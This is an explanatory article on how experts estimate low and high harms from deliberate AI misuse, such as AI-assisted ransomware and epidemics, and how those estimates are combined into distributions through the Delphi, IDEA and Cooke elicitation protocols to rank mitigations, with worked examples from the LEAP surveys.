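# Expert estimates of low and high harm from AI misuse, and their use in ranking mitigations

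## What low and high harm estimates are, and what they are used for

Low and high harm estimates are the lower and upper figures that experts give for the damage a misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) could do, measured in deaths, money or some other unit. Misuse means that a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or developing a pathogen. Governments and AI developers cannot carry out every mitigation at once, so they gather these estimates to help them choose. Mitigations are measures that reduce the chance or size of a harm. They can apply to the AI system (training it to refuse certain requests), its release (checking who gets access to the strongest functions) or the wider society (repairing software flaws faster, stockpiling protective equipment).

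For most hazards, people can choose mitigations using records of past harm, such as insurers' decades of claims for house fires. No comparable records exist for epidemics that someone starts with an AI system's help, and the records of AI-assisted cybercrime are short and partly concern systems that developers have since replaced. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with contributions from over 100 experts, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma", because a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed. Expert estimates are a way to decide before that data is available.

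### Scenarios, baselines and expected harm

"Harm from AI hacking" is too vague to put a number on, since two experts may picture different attackers and count different losses. An estimate therefore starts with a misuse scenario, which specifies who uses an AI system to cause harm, how they do it, and what damage results. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) ask in turn whether an AI system can do a given malicious task at all, how well it does it, and whether people use it that way in practice. They point out that the likelihood of misuse depends on the model and also on the skills, resources and intentions of potential misusers, which are hard for outsiders to observe. Testing the AI system is therefore not enough to estimate the harm. A model that writes excellent phishing emails adds little harm if the gangs who want such emails already write good ones.

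That last point is the reason for separating baseline risk from marginal risk. Baseline risk is the harm expected per year without the AI capability in question. Marginal risk, or uplift, is the harm expected with the capability, minus the baseline. Suppose a type of fraud costs a country $4 billion a year and would cost $5 billion once criminals have a certain AI tool. The marginal risk is $1 billion a year, which is the most that safeguards on the tool could save. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates the same idea with a drawing of a ladder. Every actor already has some of the rungs, AI supplies others, and the rungs still missing separate the actor from the harm. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), the difference should be measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would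 kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The harm to subtract depends on what "without the AI capability" means. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI (only the technology of 2023, for example) with one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. Suppose five models are released in a row, and each adds $1 billion a year to losses from fraud. After the fifth, annual losses are $5 billion higher than they would be without any of the models, but only $1 billion higher than with the first four. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises without anyone detecting it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the research organisation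 GovAI, argues that a company that takes its competitors' models as the baseline may also wrongly conclude that it can weaken its own mitigations without adding to the risk. An expert may give a very low harm estimate because they have a later baseline in mind, not because they are optimistic.

Expected harm is the probability-weighted average of harm over a stated period, usually a year. A scenario with a 1% chance per year of a $50 billion loss, and otherwise no loss, has an expected harm of $500 million a year. A scenario that costs $500 million every year has the same expected harm, though most finance ministers would treat the two differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts, cites advice from the risk-management standard ISO 31000 to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and allocate effort in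 proportion to expected harm.

### Why anyone asks experts

Laboratory tests measure what a model can do on a set task, but not how many people will try an attack, how many will fail for reasons unrelated to AI, or how much a successful attack costs its victims. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates these quantities through expert elicitation, the structured questioning of specialists, and cites the nuclear industry as a precedent. It also acknowledges that experts have personal biases and differ in how well they draw inferences, a known weakness of the method.

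To limit those biases, researchers use an elicitation protocol, a fixed procedure for questioning experts, sharing their reasons and combining their answers. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may revise their own. Researchers using these protocols generally ask for numbers, since "likely" and "unlikely" mean different things to different people.

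The expert can give a direct estimate of total risk, without any breakdown, or the researchers can supply a risk model, which splits a scenario into factors and calculates the total from them. For example, if 200 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victims $20 million, the total is 200 × 10 × 0.05 × $20 million, or $2 billion a year. An expert who can sensibly estimate the success rate may have no useful opinion on the $2 billion total. But using a model adds model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model has the right parts and joins them correctly. If the model omits a costly kind of damage, every expert's answer will omit it too.

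Some panels add superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. That record is evidence of good calibration, meaning that their stated confidence matches the share of their answers that prove right. About nine in ten of the ranges that a well-calibrated person gives with 90% confidence contain the true value. Calibration can't be checked this way for catastrophes that have never happened, because there are no outcomes to compare with the estimates.

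### Four meanings of "optimistic" and "pessimistic"

People often label the lower of two harm figures optimistic and the higher one pessimistic. At least four different things go by those labels.

Low and high estimates can be the ends of a single expert's probability range. By default, "low estimate" means the 5th percentile and "high estimate" means the 95th. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the harm will fall below the low figure, a 5% chance that it will exceed the high figure, and a 90% chance that it will fall in between. The high figure is therefore not a worst case. The width of the range is called within-expert uncertainty. Some researchers ask for different percentiles. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) collect the 25th, 50th and 75th in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a paper on the Forecasting Research Institute's regular expert survey (LEAP). Half of the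 expert's probability then lies outside the range, and a reader who mistakes it for a 90% range will think the panel is far more confident than it is. Analysts can use several question formats to get these percentiles from experts, and they usually fit a curve through them afterwards.

Best and worst cases can also be given without probabilities. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British policymakers five futures to test their plans against. They range from "Slow Burn", where security measures contain most harms, to "Take-Off", where AI systems that do not act as intended pose severe risks. The likelihood of each future is outside the document's scope, and none is meant as a prediction. This is reasonable because policymakers can check whether a plan would hold up in Take-Off without knowing how probable Take-Off is, although they would need that probability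 to work out how much the plan is worth. The "reasonable worst case" used in government emergency planning is similar.

In a conditional estimate, the expert assumes a mild or a severe world and estimates the harm in it. Saeri and colleagues asked about each risk in two worlds, one where governments and organisations carry on as they do now and one where they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts against AI risks. For weapons and cyberattacks, the panel's mean probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) was 21% in the first world and 12% in the second. MIT FutureTech explains that the experts spread 100 points over five levels of severity within each world. This gives a full probability distribution for each world, but none across the two. The researchers say their short description of the mitigated world let different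 experts imagine different policies, so the nine-point gap is rough.

Finally, the low and high figures may come from different people. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century, including a group of "concerned" participants. The gap between such groups' central estimates reflects expert disagreement, which can exist even when every participant is quite sure of their own estimate. In the first three LEAP surveys, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation in forecasts to uncertainty within forecasters and 51% to differences between them, so a report that gives only one of the two leaves out about half of the variation.

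### Slow and rapid progress in LEAP Wave 9

The clearest published example of the conditional reading comes from the ninth LEAP survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as an event, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period within that period. Experts estimated its probability twice, first assuming slow progress in AI capabilities up to 2030 and then assuming rapid progress. The survey also asked about losses from cyber-enabled crime, as reported by victims to the FBI, under both assumptions. All figures below are medians over the expert panel.

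| Question | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Reported cybercrime losses, 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Reported cybercrime losses, 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Reported cybercrime losses, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The institute summarises the catastrophe forecasts as a roughly fivefold increase, which is accurate for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold but amounts to less than one percentage point, compared with eight points for 2100, so here too the ratio is the wrong basis for planning.

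The 2% and 10% figures are both middle estimates, with a spread of opinion around each. They are not a typical expert's low and high estimates, or the views of the calmest and most alarmed experts. On the cybercrime question, for example, experts in the rapid world scenario put a one-in-four chance on losses of $93 billion or more in 2031. Reporting that experts expect "between $46 billion and $93 billion" would combine the middle estimate for one world with the upper quartile for another, so the range would be meaningless.

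AI could also stall or disappoint, which would leave it less capable than in the "slow" scenario. In the first survey's wording, as printed by Murphy and colleagues, AI in the slow world of 2030 can handle roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours. The Government Office for Science cites a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which leading models in February 2026 completed software tasks about 12 hours long around half the time. Test tasks differ from freelance jobs, and the LEAP wording also requires low cost and reliability, but by this measure the slow world looks close to the present. Because the slow world already contains plenty of capable AI, the $24 billion difference between the two cybercrime medians for 2031 does not measure the marginal risk of AI.

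Merging the two columns into a single probability requires a weight for each scenario. The first LEAP survey gives 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid, but these are the experts' forecasts of the share of the panel that would pick each description at the end of 2030, which is not quite the probability that the description comes true. The Forecasting Research Institute changed its wording after critics objected to the presentation of the 23% as a plain probability, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The survey also included a moderate scenario, for which the published Wave 9 summary gives no catastrophe figure. If the shares are used as weights anyway, and the moderate scenario's risk by 2100 is assumed to be between 2% and 10%, the merged figure is between 3.8% and 7.8%. Even this range relies on averaging medians, which is not strictly valid.

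The gap between the columns is also not the effect of slowing AI down, because a world of rapid progress probably differs from a slow one in other ways, such as how fiercely companies and states compete. The institute claims only that its scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the additional risk.

The estimates depend heavily on how the event is defined. Another question in the same wave defined the harm as an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%. Neither question separates misuse from accident, so Wave 9 is a good example of conditional estimates but only indirect evidence on misuse.

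### One pair of figures, four decisions

In an invented scenario, criminal gangs use a general-purpose AI system to write software that locks companies' files, and then demand a ransom. The low and high estimates of how much this adds to losses next year, compared with a baseline without the AI system, are $1 billion and $100 billion. A government could require strict identity checks on the system's users, which would cost $10 billion a year and halve the added loss, whatever its size. On average, the checks are worth their cost if the expected added loss is above $20 billion.

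Suppose the pair is one expert's 5th and 95th percentiles, and the expert's uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, a common choice for quantities that could differ by factors of ten. The median is then the geometric mean of the two percentiles, √(1 × 100) = 10, or $10 billion. The average is higher because the curve has a long upper tail. Its spread is σ = ln(100) ÷ (2 × 1.645) ≈ 1.40, and the average is 10 × exp(σ²/2) ≈ 26.6, or $26.6 billion. The checks would save $13.3 billion on average and cost $10 billion, so the government should introduce them, even though the expert's estimate implies a 69% chance that they will cost more than they save next year. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed curve. The two percentiles alone guarantee only that the average harm is at least $5.9 billion, and they set no upper limit on it.

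If the pair is a best and a worst case without probabilities, the government can't compute an average. It can fall back on a rule such as minimising the worst outcome, which favours the checks because the worst year costs $60 billion with them ($10 billion for the checks and $50 billion in losses) and $100 billion without. But the rule would favour the checks even if the worst case had a one-in-a-million chance. A better use of the pair is to calculate how probable the worst case would have to be for the checks to be worth their cost, which is about 19% if only these two outcomes are possible. Experts can then be asked whether the worst case is more likely than that, a much narrower question than the original one.

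The 19% threshold also applies if the figures are the expected losses in a world of slow and a world of rapid AI progress. But there is now another option, because it will become clear which world we are in. If the rapid world has a probability of 20%, never introducing the checks costs $20.8 billion on average, and introducing them now costs almost the same, $20.4 billion. Preparing them and switching them on only if progress turns out to be rapid costs $12.8 billion. This assumes that the government recognises the rapid world in time and can act at once, both of which are doubtful. Even so, the conditional reading supports a trigger and an early-warning system, whereas the single expert's range supported acting now.

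Now suppose the two figures are the central estimates of the least and most worried experts. Whether the checks are worthwhile then depends on how one combines the estimates. The arithmetic mean is $50.5 billion, which makes the checks well worth their cost, but the geometric mean is $10 billion, which makes them a waste of money. If the two experts belong to a panel of twenty whose other members all agree with the less worried one, the arithmetic mean drops to just under $6 billion. The extremes also tend to move apart as a panel grows, because a larger panel is more likely to include someone with unusual views. On this reading, the first priority is to find out why the two experts disagree. If the government thinks each is equally likely to be right, an investigation that settled the question before the government had to decide would be worth up to $4.75 billion for the first year alone.

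### From scenario to ranking

The use of harm estimates to order mitigations is a chain of five steps.

1. Researchers specify the misuse scenario: actor, method, damage, period and baseline.
2. Each expert gives a range for the harm, directly or factor by factor.
3. The researchers combine the ranges into one distribution, or report them side by side.
4. Experts or modellers estimate how far each mitigation would shift that distribution.
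5. Someone ranks the mitigations by the harm they avert, usually against what they cost.

Studies tend to stop before completing all five steps. LEAP Wave 9 has a broadly defined event, conditional estimates and a panel median, but no mitigations. Saeri and colleagues go a little further by including a mitigated world, but it combines all measures, so it cannot be used to rank them. The Forecasting Research Institute reaches the fourth step in its biological study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. It asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters for the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic, then for the same risk given certain AI capabilities and given certain safeguards. No published study appears to complete all five steps for both cyber and biological misuse.

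The fourth step deserves more attention than it usually gets, because spending on the worst scenario may not prevent the most harm. A measure that reduces an expected harm of $10 billion by $3 billion is better than an equally costly one that reduces an expected harm of $50 billion by $1 billion.

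## How experts are asked for a range, and how it becomes a distribution

A security specialist asked for the least and the most that AI-assisted fraud could cost next year will probably give two figures that are too close together. If ten specialists are asked together, the most senior may speak first and the others may drift towards her figure. Researchers have designed elicitation protocols to counter these faults, and Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model are among the best known. All three usually produce two or three numbers per expert. Expected harm depends on a whole probability distribution, so the analyst still has to fit a curve to those numbers, and the choice of curve can matter as much as the choice of protocol.

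### Delphi: anonymous rounds with feedback

Researchers at RAND, an American defence research institute, developed the Delphi method early in the Cold War to estimate the probability, frequency and intensity of enemy attacks. None of these attacks had happened, so the researchers had no past cases to count.

As in Saeri and colleagues' survey, experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. A facilitator circulates a written summary between rounds, which continue until the answers stop changing or the planned rounds run out. Anonymity keeps rank and force of personality from influencing the result, and lets people change their minds without embarrassment.

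Delphi panels have forecast well in some cases and badly in others. In one business case from the 1970s, a panel forecast the first two years' sales of a new product to within 3–4%, while quantitative methods missed by 10–15% and unstructured forecasts by about 20%. But experts can also converge on a wrong answer. If they have all read the same mistaken report, the summary they are shown will repeat its mistake, and the spread of their answers will still shrink. Readers of a harm estimate may then mistake the narrow spread for knowledge. Some recent Delphi studies record minority views and do not push for consensus.

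A written summary is also a poor way to discover that two experts have understood the question differently.

### IDEA: discussion without consensus

The IDEA protocol adds discussion to the Delphi method, and its name stands for its four steps. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes these steps in detail.

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question, looks for evidence and privately gives a range and a best guess.
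2. Discuss: a facilitator shows the group everyone's answers under code names and asks what could make the true figure higher or lower.
3. Estimate: each expert gives a second private answer.
4. Aggregate: an analyst combines the second answers mathematically, usually by averaging.

The experts do not have to agree at any point. The discussion lets them clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. In the guide's example, a group estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count per two-minute survey tow on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the best guesses were 0.5 or lower, but the other was high enough to raise the group's mean to 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their answers and the mean fell to 0.32. The divers' count was 0.14. An expert on AI misuse who answers in millions when the question asks for billions would distort an average in the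 same way.

The protocol also addresses anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. Facilitators hold back most background data until after the first round so that experts begin with their own reasoning. Hemming and colleagues recommend ten to twenty participants, since groups improve little beyond six to twelve members and some people always drop out.

The best test of the whole protocol comes from the same reef. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 participants in eight groups 14 questions about future measurements, such as water temperature and turtle strandings. They later compared the answers to 13 of these with monitoring data. The groups' 80% ranges contained the true value 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards. The second figure is close to the ideal of 80%, though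 the gain amounts to one more question out of 13. Of the 44 people who changed a best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. The study had no control group that revised its answers without discussion, so a second look at the questions may explain some or all of the improvement.

The reef study also tested the usual ways of choosing experts, and found that neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. Some of the most accurate participants had not been recommended by their colleagues. Pooling all 58 people who stayed to the end did no better than the typical group of five to nine. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* similarly found that more confident individuals were no more accurate on average. For a panel on AI misuse, these results favour a dozen varied people who understand the question over one famous expert, although AI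 misuse experts, unlike reef ecologists, often cannot look up last year's value.

The time given to each step varies widely. Reef participants had two weeks for their first answers and ten days for discussion. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI workshop in which experts had seven and a half minutes to investigate each question, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise their answers. Both count as IDEA, but the reef results are weak evidence that the faster version works.

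### Four answers and a common scale

For a quantity such as a financial loss, the IDEA question has four parts:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible value?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The words "realistically" and "plausible" discourage experts from giving limits too extreme to be useful, since an expert asked for the "lowest possible loss" can always say zero. The confidence scale starts at 50% because a lower figure would imply that the truth is more likely to lie outside the range than inside it, which experts seldom mean. The guide drops the fourth part when the quantity is the probability of a single event, because experts would have to state their confidence in their own degree of belief.

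The answers are not yet comparable, because one expert's range may carry 60% confidence and another's 95%. The analyst therefore rescales every range to the same level. If *L* is the lowest value, *U* the highest, *B* the best guess, *C* the stated confidence and *S* the common level, then:

- new lower end = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*
- new upper end = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

Harms from misuse can differ by factors of a thousand, so powers of ten are a convenient scale, on which 9 means 10⁹ dollars, or $1 billion. Suppose an expert gives a lowest value of 8.5 (about $316 million), a best guess of 9 and a highest value of 10 ($10 billion), and is 60% confident that the true value lies in this range. Widening it to a 90% range multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60 = 1.5. The lower end becomes 9 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 8.25 and the upper end becomes 9 + 1 × 1.5 = 10.5,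 so the range in dollars now runs from about $178 million to $32 billion.

The same calculation in plain dollars puts the lower end at minus $26 million, which is impossible for a loss, and the upper end at $14.5 billion, less than half its previous value. The guide's remedy for impossible ends is to cut the range off at the boundary, but that leaves the upper end unchanged.

The straight-line formula is also a rough approximation. If the expert's belief follows a bell curve on each side of the best guess, measured in powers of ten, going from 60% to 90% confidence means multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end by about 1.95, not 1.5. The range would then run from $105 million to $90 billion. Hemming and colleagues chose the simple formula mainly to let experts compare ranges during the discussion, and they report that more elaborate methods make little difference to the graphs.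 That is a fair defence for a graph, but a weaker one if the analyst later treats the upper end as a 95th percentile and computes expected harm from it. Under the protocol, experts see their rescaled ranges and can correct them in the second round, and if the analyst skips that step, the ends come partly from the formula rather than from the expert.

### Ranges that are too narrow

In experiments, people's 90% ranges typically contain the true value only about 50% of the time. Psychologists call this overprecision, and expertise does not reliably correct it. When information technology professionals and students estimated quantities about the industry and about the students' university, the experts' ranges had midpoints closer to the true values but were narrower. These effects cancelled out, so experts and novices missed equally often.

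Better questions reduce experts' overconfidence but don't eliminate it. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, asked epidemiologists, public health specialists and ecologists for ranges on quantities in their own fields, such as infection rates. Across three studies, the experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68% of the time. This was much better than in earlier research, but still below the 80% the experts expected.

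People may give ranges that are too narrow because they settle on a best guess and then do not move far enough from it. Another possible explanation is that they recall only a little of what they know and build the whole range from that. Experts on AI misuse may also feel social pressure to give a narrow range, since someone who answers "between $100 million and $100 billion" can sound as if they know nothing.

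Several remedies address the first two explanations.

Asking separately for the low and high ends of a range makes people search their memory twice. Soll and Klayman found that asking this way slightly reduced overconfidence, according to Hu and Simmons (2023). *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) describes a related experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which different people supplied the two ends, and the combined range was wider than when one person gave both.

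The fourth part of the IDEA question asks experts how confident they are in their range, which is later rescaled to a standard confidence level. Experts choose their own level because people appear to be better at judging how sure they are of a given range than at constructing a range for a level fixed in advance. In two of the three studies by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, the four-part question produced less overconfidence than a three-part version with a fixed level. The estimated effect was moderate (0.61 standard deviations), but its margin of error runs from 0.04 to 1.18, so the effect could be close to zero.

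IDEA also asks for the low and high ends of the range before the best guess, on the theory that an early best guess acts as an anchor. Mandel and colleagues tested this with 550 members of the public, who estimated percentages such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. Participants gave their best guess first in half the conditions and last in the other half. The order had no significant effect on the width of the ranges or on how often they contained the truth, and the 80% ranges contained it only 62–67% of the time. Best guesses were slightly more accurate when they came last, but the difference was significant in only one of nine comparisons. The participants were not experts and had no discussion round, so this is not a test of IDEA as a whole. Still, asking for the best guess last probably achieves little, though it takes no extra effort.

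The confidence level requested also affects how well calibrated a range is. Mandel and colleagues cite an experiment by Budescu and Du in which 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges were about right and 50% ranges were too wide. If that holds for experts on AI, the 25th and 75th percentiles that the LEAP survey collects may be more trustworthy than a typical expert's 5th and 95th. But they are less useful for estimating the worst outcomes, since a quarter of the probability lies above the upper figure.

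The most promising format asks experts for probabilities instead of a range. In the method Haran calls Subjective Probability Interval Estimates, or SPIES, the researcher divides all possible values into bins, and the expert gives each bin a probability so that the total is 100%. In Haran's experiments this reduced overprecision and sometimes eliminated it, presumably because experts have to consider the extreme bins to fill in the form. Saeri and colleagues' panel similarly spread 100 points over five levels of severity. However, the top bin usually has no upper limit, so the format doesn't show how bad the worst outcomes could be.

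*Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* lists training among common remedies, along with feedback, incentives and warnings about overconfidence. The IDEA guide suggests practice questions that can be checked within days, such as questions about the weather or stock prices. This practice should at least teach people what 90% confidence means, but it is much less certain to help them estimate losses from a new kind of attack.

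### Cooke's classical model: weighting by performance

Roger Cooke's classical model assumes that some experts will be overconfident whatever the question format, and identifies which ones. The analyst asks each expert the questions of interest and also calibration questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every question. The analyst then calculates two scores.

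The calibration score measures whether true values fall where they should. The three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals, and for a perfectly calibrated expert the long-run shares of true values are *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). If *s* stands for the shares that actually fell in each interval over *N* questions, the mismatch is

*D* = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*).

The score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2*ND*. This is approximately the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score near 0 means that bad luck is not a credible explanation for the expert's result.

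The information score measures how concentrated the expert's answers are. For each question the analyst sets a background range, which has width *W* and is wide enough to cover all the experts' answers. If *wᵢ* is the width of each of the expert's four intervals, then

information = ln *W* + Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*wᵢ*).

An expert who spreads probability evenly over the whole background range scores zero for information, and narrower answers score higher. The analyst averages the information scores over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, and is zero if calibration is below a cut-off.

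In an invented example, three experts answer 20 calibration questions about losses, which are expressed as powers of ten. To keep the arithmetic short, the background range is 7 to 12 ($10 million to $1 trillion) for every question, and the widths of each expert's intervals don't change between questions.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
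| Calibration score | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| Typical 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | 8, 9.5, 11 | 8.5, 9.5, 10.5 | 9, 9.5, 10 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Calibration × information | 0.23 | 0.058 | 0.0002 |
| Weight, with a cut-off of 0.05 | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Expert B's shares are (0.15, 0.35, 0.35, 0.15), so the mismatch is 0.3 × ln(3) + 0.7 × ln(0.35/0.45) ≈ 0.154. This makes 2*ND* about 6.1, and the chance of exceeding that is 0.10. Expert A's information score is ln(5) + 0.1 × ln(0.05/1) + 0.9 × ln(0.45/1.5) ≈ 0.23.

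Expert C's 90% ranges contained half the true values, which is typical in experiments. Her answers are five times as informative as A's, but this does not help her, because calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands while information scores usually differ by much less. An expert therefore can't get more weight by giving narrow ranges that miss the true values. Expert B missed six times out of twenty and still gets a fifth of the weight, because twenty questions are too few to rule out bad luck.

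Many real experts resemble C. In 33 professional studies since 2006, 227 of 320 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, and half scored below 0.005. But 25 of the studies had at least one expert with an acceptable score. Weighting by performance gave the best combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, against three for equal weights and four for a simple average of the experts' percentiles. That comparison favors performance weighting, because the analysts set the weights and scored the results on the same questions. Performance weights also do better on questions that weren't used to set them, though they lose some calibration. People who use the classical model produced nearly all of this evidence.

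The main difficulty is finding suitable calibration questions. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable because experts' scores on them do not predict how well they estimate quantities in their own field. For ransomware, an analyst could ask about next quarter's reported incidents or the average payment. For an epidemic started with an AI system's help, there is no obvious equivalent, and a good score on ordinary disease statistics would be only loosely relevant. Where suitable questions exist, analysts can combine the protocols. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, which covers an oyster parasite, used IDEA's discussion together with 15 calibration questions.

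### From three numbers to a curve

Suppose Expert A now estimates the annual loss from an AI misuse scenario and gives the same figures as in the table: $0.1 billion, $3.2 billion and $100 billion. These three numbers do not determine an expected harm, so an analyst has to assume a shape for the rest of the distribution. If the panel has other members, the analyst also has to choose among rival rules for pooling their answers.

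Hemming and colleagues say they did not design the IDEA question to produce a probability distribution. They note that it does not specify whether the best guess is a mean, a median or a most likely value, and that nobody has yet tested a standard way of fitting curves to the answers. The reef study adds that an expert who is 60% confident in a range has not said how the other 40% divides between values below and above it.

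The table shows how four common choices turn Expert A's numbers into a distribution. A triangular curve rises in a straight line from the low end to the most likely value, then falls in a straight line to the high end. A PERT curve uses the same three points but is smooth and puts more weight near the most likely value.

| Curve | Reading of the three numbers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | Ends are the 5th and 95th percentiles | $3.2 billion | $29 billion |
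| PERT | Ends are hard limits, $3.2 billion is most likely | $15 billion | $19 billion |
| Triangular | Ends are hard limits, $3.2 billion is most likely | $30 billion | $34 billion |
| PERT in powers of ten | Ends are hard limits, 9.5 is most likely | $3.2 billion | $7 billion |

The lognormal figures come from the formulas in the earlier ransomware example, with a spread σ of about 2.10. If *a* is the low end, *m* the most likely value and *b* the high end, the PERT mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, or (0.1 + 12.6 + 100)/6 ≈ 18.8. The triangular mean is (*a* + *m* + *b*)/3 ≈ 34.4.

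The triangular curve has a higher mean than the lognormal curve, even though it allows no loss above $100 billion and the lognormal curve has no upper limit. The triangular curve falls in a straight line, on a dollar scale, from $3.2 billion to $100 billion, so it gives a 26% chance of losing more than $50 billion, compared with 9% under the lognormal curve. It also gives an even chance of losing more than $30 billion. If Expert A meant $3.2 billion as her median, the triangular curve does not match her estimate. An analyst can catch this by asking her whether she thinks the loss is as likely as not to exceed $30 billion.

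The lognormal curve can also misrepresent an expert's view. In this example, its most likely value in dollars is about $38 million, well below her low estimate. That is harmless if her best guess was a median, but wrong if she meant the most likely loss.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use beta curves, which cannot go below 0 or above 1, for probabilities and PERT curves for quantities such as losses. They adjust each curve's limits until its percentiles match the expert's range as closely as possible, rather than treating the expert's lowest and highest values as hard limits. This takes account of how confident the experts said they were, but a PERT curve cannot fit every range closely. If Expert A's curve starts at zero, peaks at $3.2 billion and has its 95th percentile at $100 billion, its 5th percentile is about $2.7 billion,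 27 times her figure. Its mean is about $38 billion, twice the mean of the PERT curve with hard limits. The fit would be better for narrower ranges.

### Why the high end governs the mean

The triangular and PERT means depend mostly on the high end of the range. Of the $18.8 billion PERT mean, the high end contributes $16.7 billion and the low end about $17 million. If the expert had given a low end of $10 million or $500 million, the result would barely have changed.

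The lognormal mean depends even more on the shape of the curve above $100 billion, the highest figure the expert gave. About two-thirds of the $29 billion mean comes from the worst 5% of outcomes, which lie above that figure, and about 41% comes from the worst 1% alone, above roughly $418 billion. The milder half of outcomes contributes less than 2%.

The mean depends much more on Expert A's high estimate than on her low one. If she doubles her high estimate to $200 billion, the mean rises from $29 billion to about $64 billion. If she raises it tenfold, to $1 trillion, the mean rises to about $504 billion. But if she instead raises her low estimate tenfold, from $0.1 billion to $1 billion, the mean falls slightly, to about $27 billion, even though she has become more pessimistic. This happens because a higher low end makes the range narrower, and a narrower lognormal curve has a thinner upper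 tail. No expert would endorse that reasoning, so analysts shouldn't take small differences between lognormal means seriously.

Correcting for overconfidence can greatly raise the mean. If Expert A's range is too narrow by the same proportion as the ranges of the experts Speirs-Bridge and colleagues studied, an analyst has to widen it by about 29%, measured in powers of ten. The median stays at $3.2 billion, but the mean rises to about $121 billion. If her 90% range is really a 50% range, as in many experiments, the corrected mean is about $1.6 quadrillion, more than ten times the annual output of the world economy.

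That figure is absurd because the curve has no upper limit and real losses do, so a cap helps. If the analyst excludes losses above $1 trillion, the original mean drops from $29 billion to $21 billion, and the 29% correction raises it only to about $35 billion. The cap is also a judgement about the scenario, but experts can debate it more usefully than they can debate σ.

PERT and triangular curves always have an upper limit, so they can leave out extreme losses. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk when harms have fat tails, meaning that extreme losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. They recommend modelling those tail risks separately.

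A simple first step is to ask Expert A how likely a loss above $100 billion is and how large such a loss would be on average. The lognormal curve implies a 5% chance and an average loss of $387 billion. If she agrees with the 5% but thinks such a loss would average $150 billion, the expected harm falls from $29 billion to about $17 billion, even though her original three numbers have not changed.

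## Separating experts' own uncertainty, disagreement between them, and doubt about the model

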